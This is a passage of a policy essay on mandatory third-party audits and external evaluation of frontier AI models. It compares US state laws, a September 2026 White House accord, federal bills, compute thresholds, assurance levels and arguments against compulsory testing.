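California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, do not require an audit. Illinois closely followed their definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but added an audit requirement. In all three states, a large developer must publish, with each new frontier model, a report summarizing how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

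Even so, this duty could considerably reduce uncertainty about who is tested. If every covered release comes with a report, outsiders can calculate a coverage rate for the large companies, the share of reports that mention an external evaluator, which they cannot do today.

The rate would still have gaps. Developers decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, and they can describe "the extent to which" outsiders were involved with a list of names and dates or a single vague sentence. A model used only inside the company needs no public report. The states could easily fix the vagueness by requiring developers to name each evaluator and state the version it tested, the dates and the level of access.

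Illinois may also publish a list of large developers. Under the version of the bill that first passed the state Senate, the list would name those that have filed a yearly disclosure statement. It would be part of a sampling frame, but it would not include their models or any developer that failed to file.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that also checks them, and a committee of independent board members that receives the reports.

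The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, saw self-policing as one of the Accord's basic terms. The Accord does allow that Congress or regulators might eventually turn the measures into law.

The companies agreed on dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

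| Due by | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a staff team that watches over model safety, engage an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for its technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Put basic in-house standards for those safeguards into effect and, if possible, have independent board members meet to check compliance |

The companies are therefore to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. That could be useful if the auditors help to make the standards stricter, but auditors who help write a standard are badly placed to criticize it later. There is also no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every date in the table even if no auditor had reached a conclusion.

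The Accord would add few companies to those that already use external testers. Five of the six signatories, counting SpaceX for xAI, appear in the Future of Life Institute's summer index, and all of those five except xAI had already named external testers. The other four companies in the index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) did not sign. The Accord might still change what outsiders examine at the six signatories, because the auditors are to look at a company's controls as well as its models. It is separate from the government's framework for testing new models, which the White House has not published.

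### Three proposals in Congress

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills, including one that would require outside audits of advanced AI developers, had reached the House floor by 17 September.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill whose duties, including independent audits, depended on a developer's size. Its supporters wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act.

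The revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm their models cause to others, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

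The MONITOR Act comes closest to the rules for drugs, which give the FDA its nearly complete list of trials. Requiring a licence for AI models would similarly give the regulator a record of every model a developer wanted to release, including those that failed. Whether the public could use that record would depend on what the regulator published. A licensing requirement alone would not cover a model that its developer never meant to release, though evaluators working inside the company might see it.

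Other proposals leave more to developers. DLA Piper (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a draft under which the federal government would license auditing organizations and large developers would choose among them. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably a step back, because it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. A company that supports audits in Illinois therefore may not support a federal power to block its models.

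A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to the Senate in September that voluntary commitments are limited to what companies allow. It asked for mandatory, independent audits and for more examination of models both before developers use them internally and before they release them.

### What a mandate leaves to the developer

A threshold based on computing power is easy to check but does not measure danger. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, but warned that the Act's threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. The Illinois threshold is ten times as high, so it covers fewer harmless models but can miss capable ones. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes $2\times10^{26}$ calculations to train today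 could be matched a year later with about $7\times10^{25}$. The later model would be just as dangerous, but the Illinois audit duty would not apply to a company that had trained nothing larger.

The revenue threshold also leaves out new companies with billions of dollars from investors but few customers, which could train a frontier model without having to be audited under Illinois law. The companies that now report the least outside testing are mostly Chinese, and an American state would struggle to collect a fine from a company that does no business in that state.

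A law with gaps can still improve the public record. In the earlier example of 100 systems, a law that required 20 of the 40 missing systems to be tested and the results published would halve the range of possible pass rates. A yearly audit of company procedures would not narrow the range, because it does not show whether any of the 40 would pass.

Illinois forbids auditors to have a financial interest in the developer, and developers may not make payment depend on the result. But auditors have an interest in being rehired the following year, and the law does not limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor. Gujarat's old rules set such a limit, but auditors chosen by the plants still filed false reports.

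Internal models remain the largest gap. The Code requires a full risk assessment, with external evaluators, at least before a model goes on the market. Until then, companies may rely on lighter checks of their own. Illinois requires a large developer to send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Those summaries are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The auditor can check whether the company followed its plan for internal models, but no outsider has to test the models themselves.

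### Levels of assurance and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish thorough audits from superficial ones. The levels differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, the best existing practice as of January 2026, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule out that the company had deceived the auditor about anything important.

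They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. METR's recent access to Anthropic's internal systems has some features of AAL-2, while a review based only on a company's written report would not. If each published audit stated its level, readers would know how much confidence to place in a clean result.

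Brundage and colleagues also want a body to supervise the auditors. They would model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American non-profit that inspects the firms auditing listed companies. The AI version would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people who moved between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before working on related matters. Brundage and colleagues leave open who should pay, but call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company.

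Each of their audit findings would also state the conditions under which it held, and would expire if the developer changed the model or its safeguards enough to break those conditions. An Illinois-style yearly audit can be out of date for most of the year. But checking for such changes automatically would require an ongoing connection to the company's systems, which many developers would resist.

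### The case against compulsory testing

Compulsory testing costs small developers proportionately more. If an audit cost $1 million, it would take 0.2% of revenue from a company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million and 10% from one with $10 million. Some small companies would sell themselves to a larger one or stop building models, leaving the market to the companies the rules were meant to control. Exempting small developers avoids this but leaves their models untested. As a compromise, the Code lets small companies ask the AI Office for support with external evaluation.

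The science of evaluation is also immature. Testers still miss abilities, and they disagree about what a given score means for safety. A law that specified today's tests would soon require the wrong ones. The Code avoids this by calling for state-of-the-art methods, but that leaves more to the developer's judgement. A sudden duty could also create more demand than good evaluators can meet. Weak evaluators would fill the gap, and their approval could be worth as little as a TRUSTe seal. The delay until 2028 in Illinois gives auditors some time to train, but it also leaves at least two more generations of models without an audit.

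Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. Companies would learn which documents satisfy the auditor, and the auditor which findings cause trouble. A legal duty does not ensure compliance either, since many drug trial results that the law requires are overdue. These are good arguments against a mandate that lacks inspections or serious penalties, but weaker ones against mandates in general.

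Compulsory testing would also increase the risk of leaks. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the company's premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. These restrictions reduce the risk, but an auditor without notes will find it harder to defend a critical finding that the company disputes.

A mandate might also make companies less open with the evaluators they already have. Anthropic gave METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team without any law requiring it. If an evaluator's findings could lead to a fine, a company might show the evaluator only what the law requires. Nobody has tested whether AI companies would do this, but lawyers routinely advise clients to. However, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and most developers have never offered anything similar.
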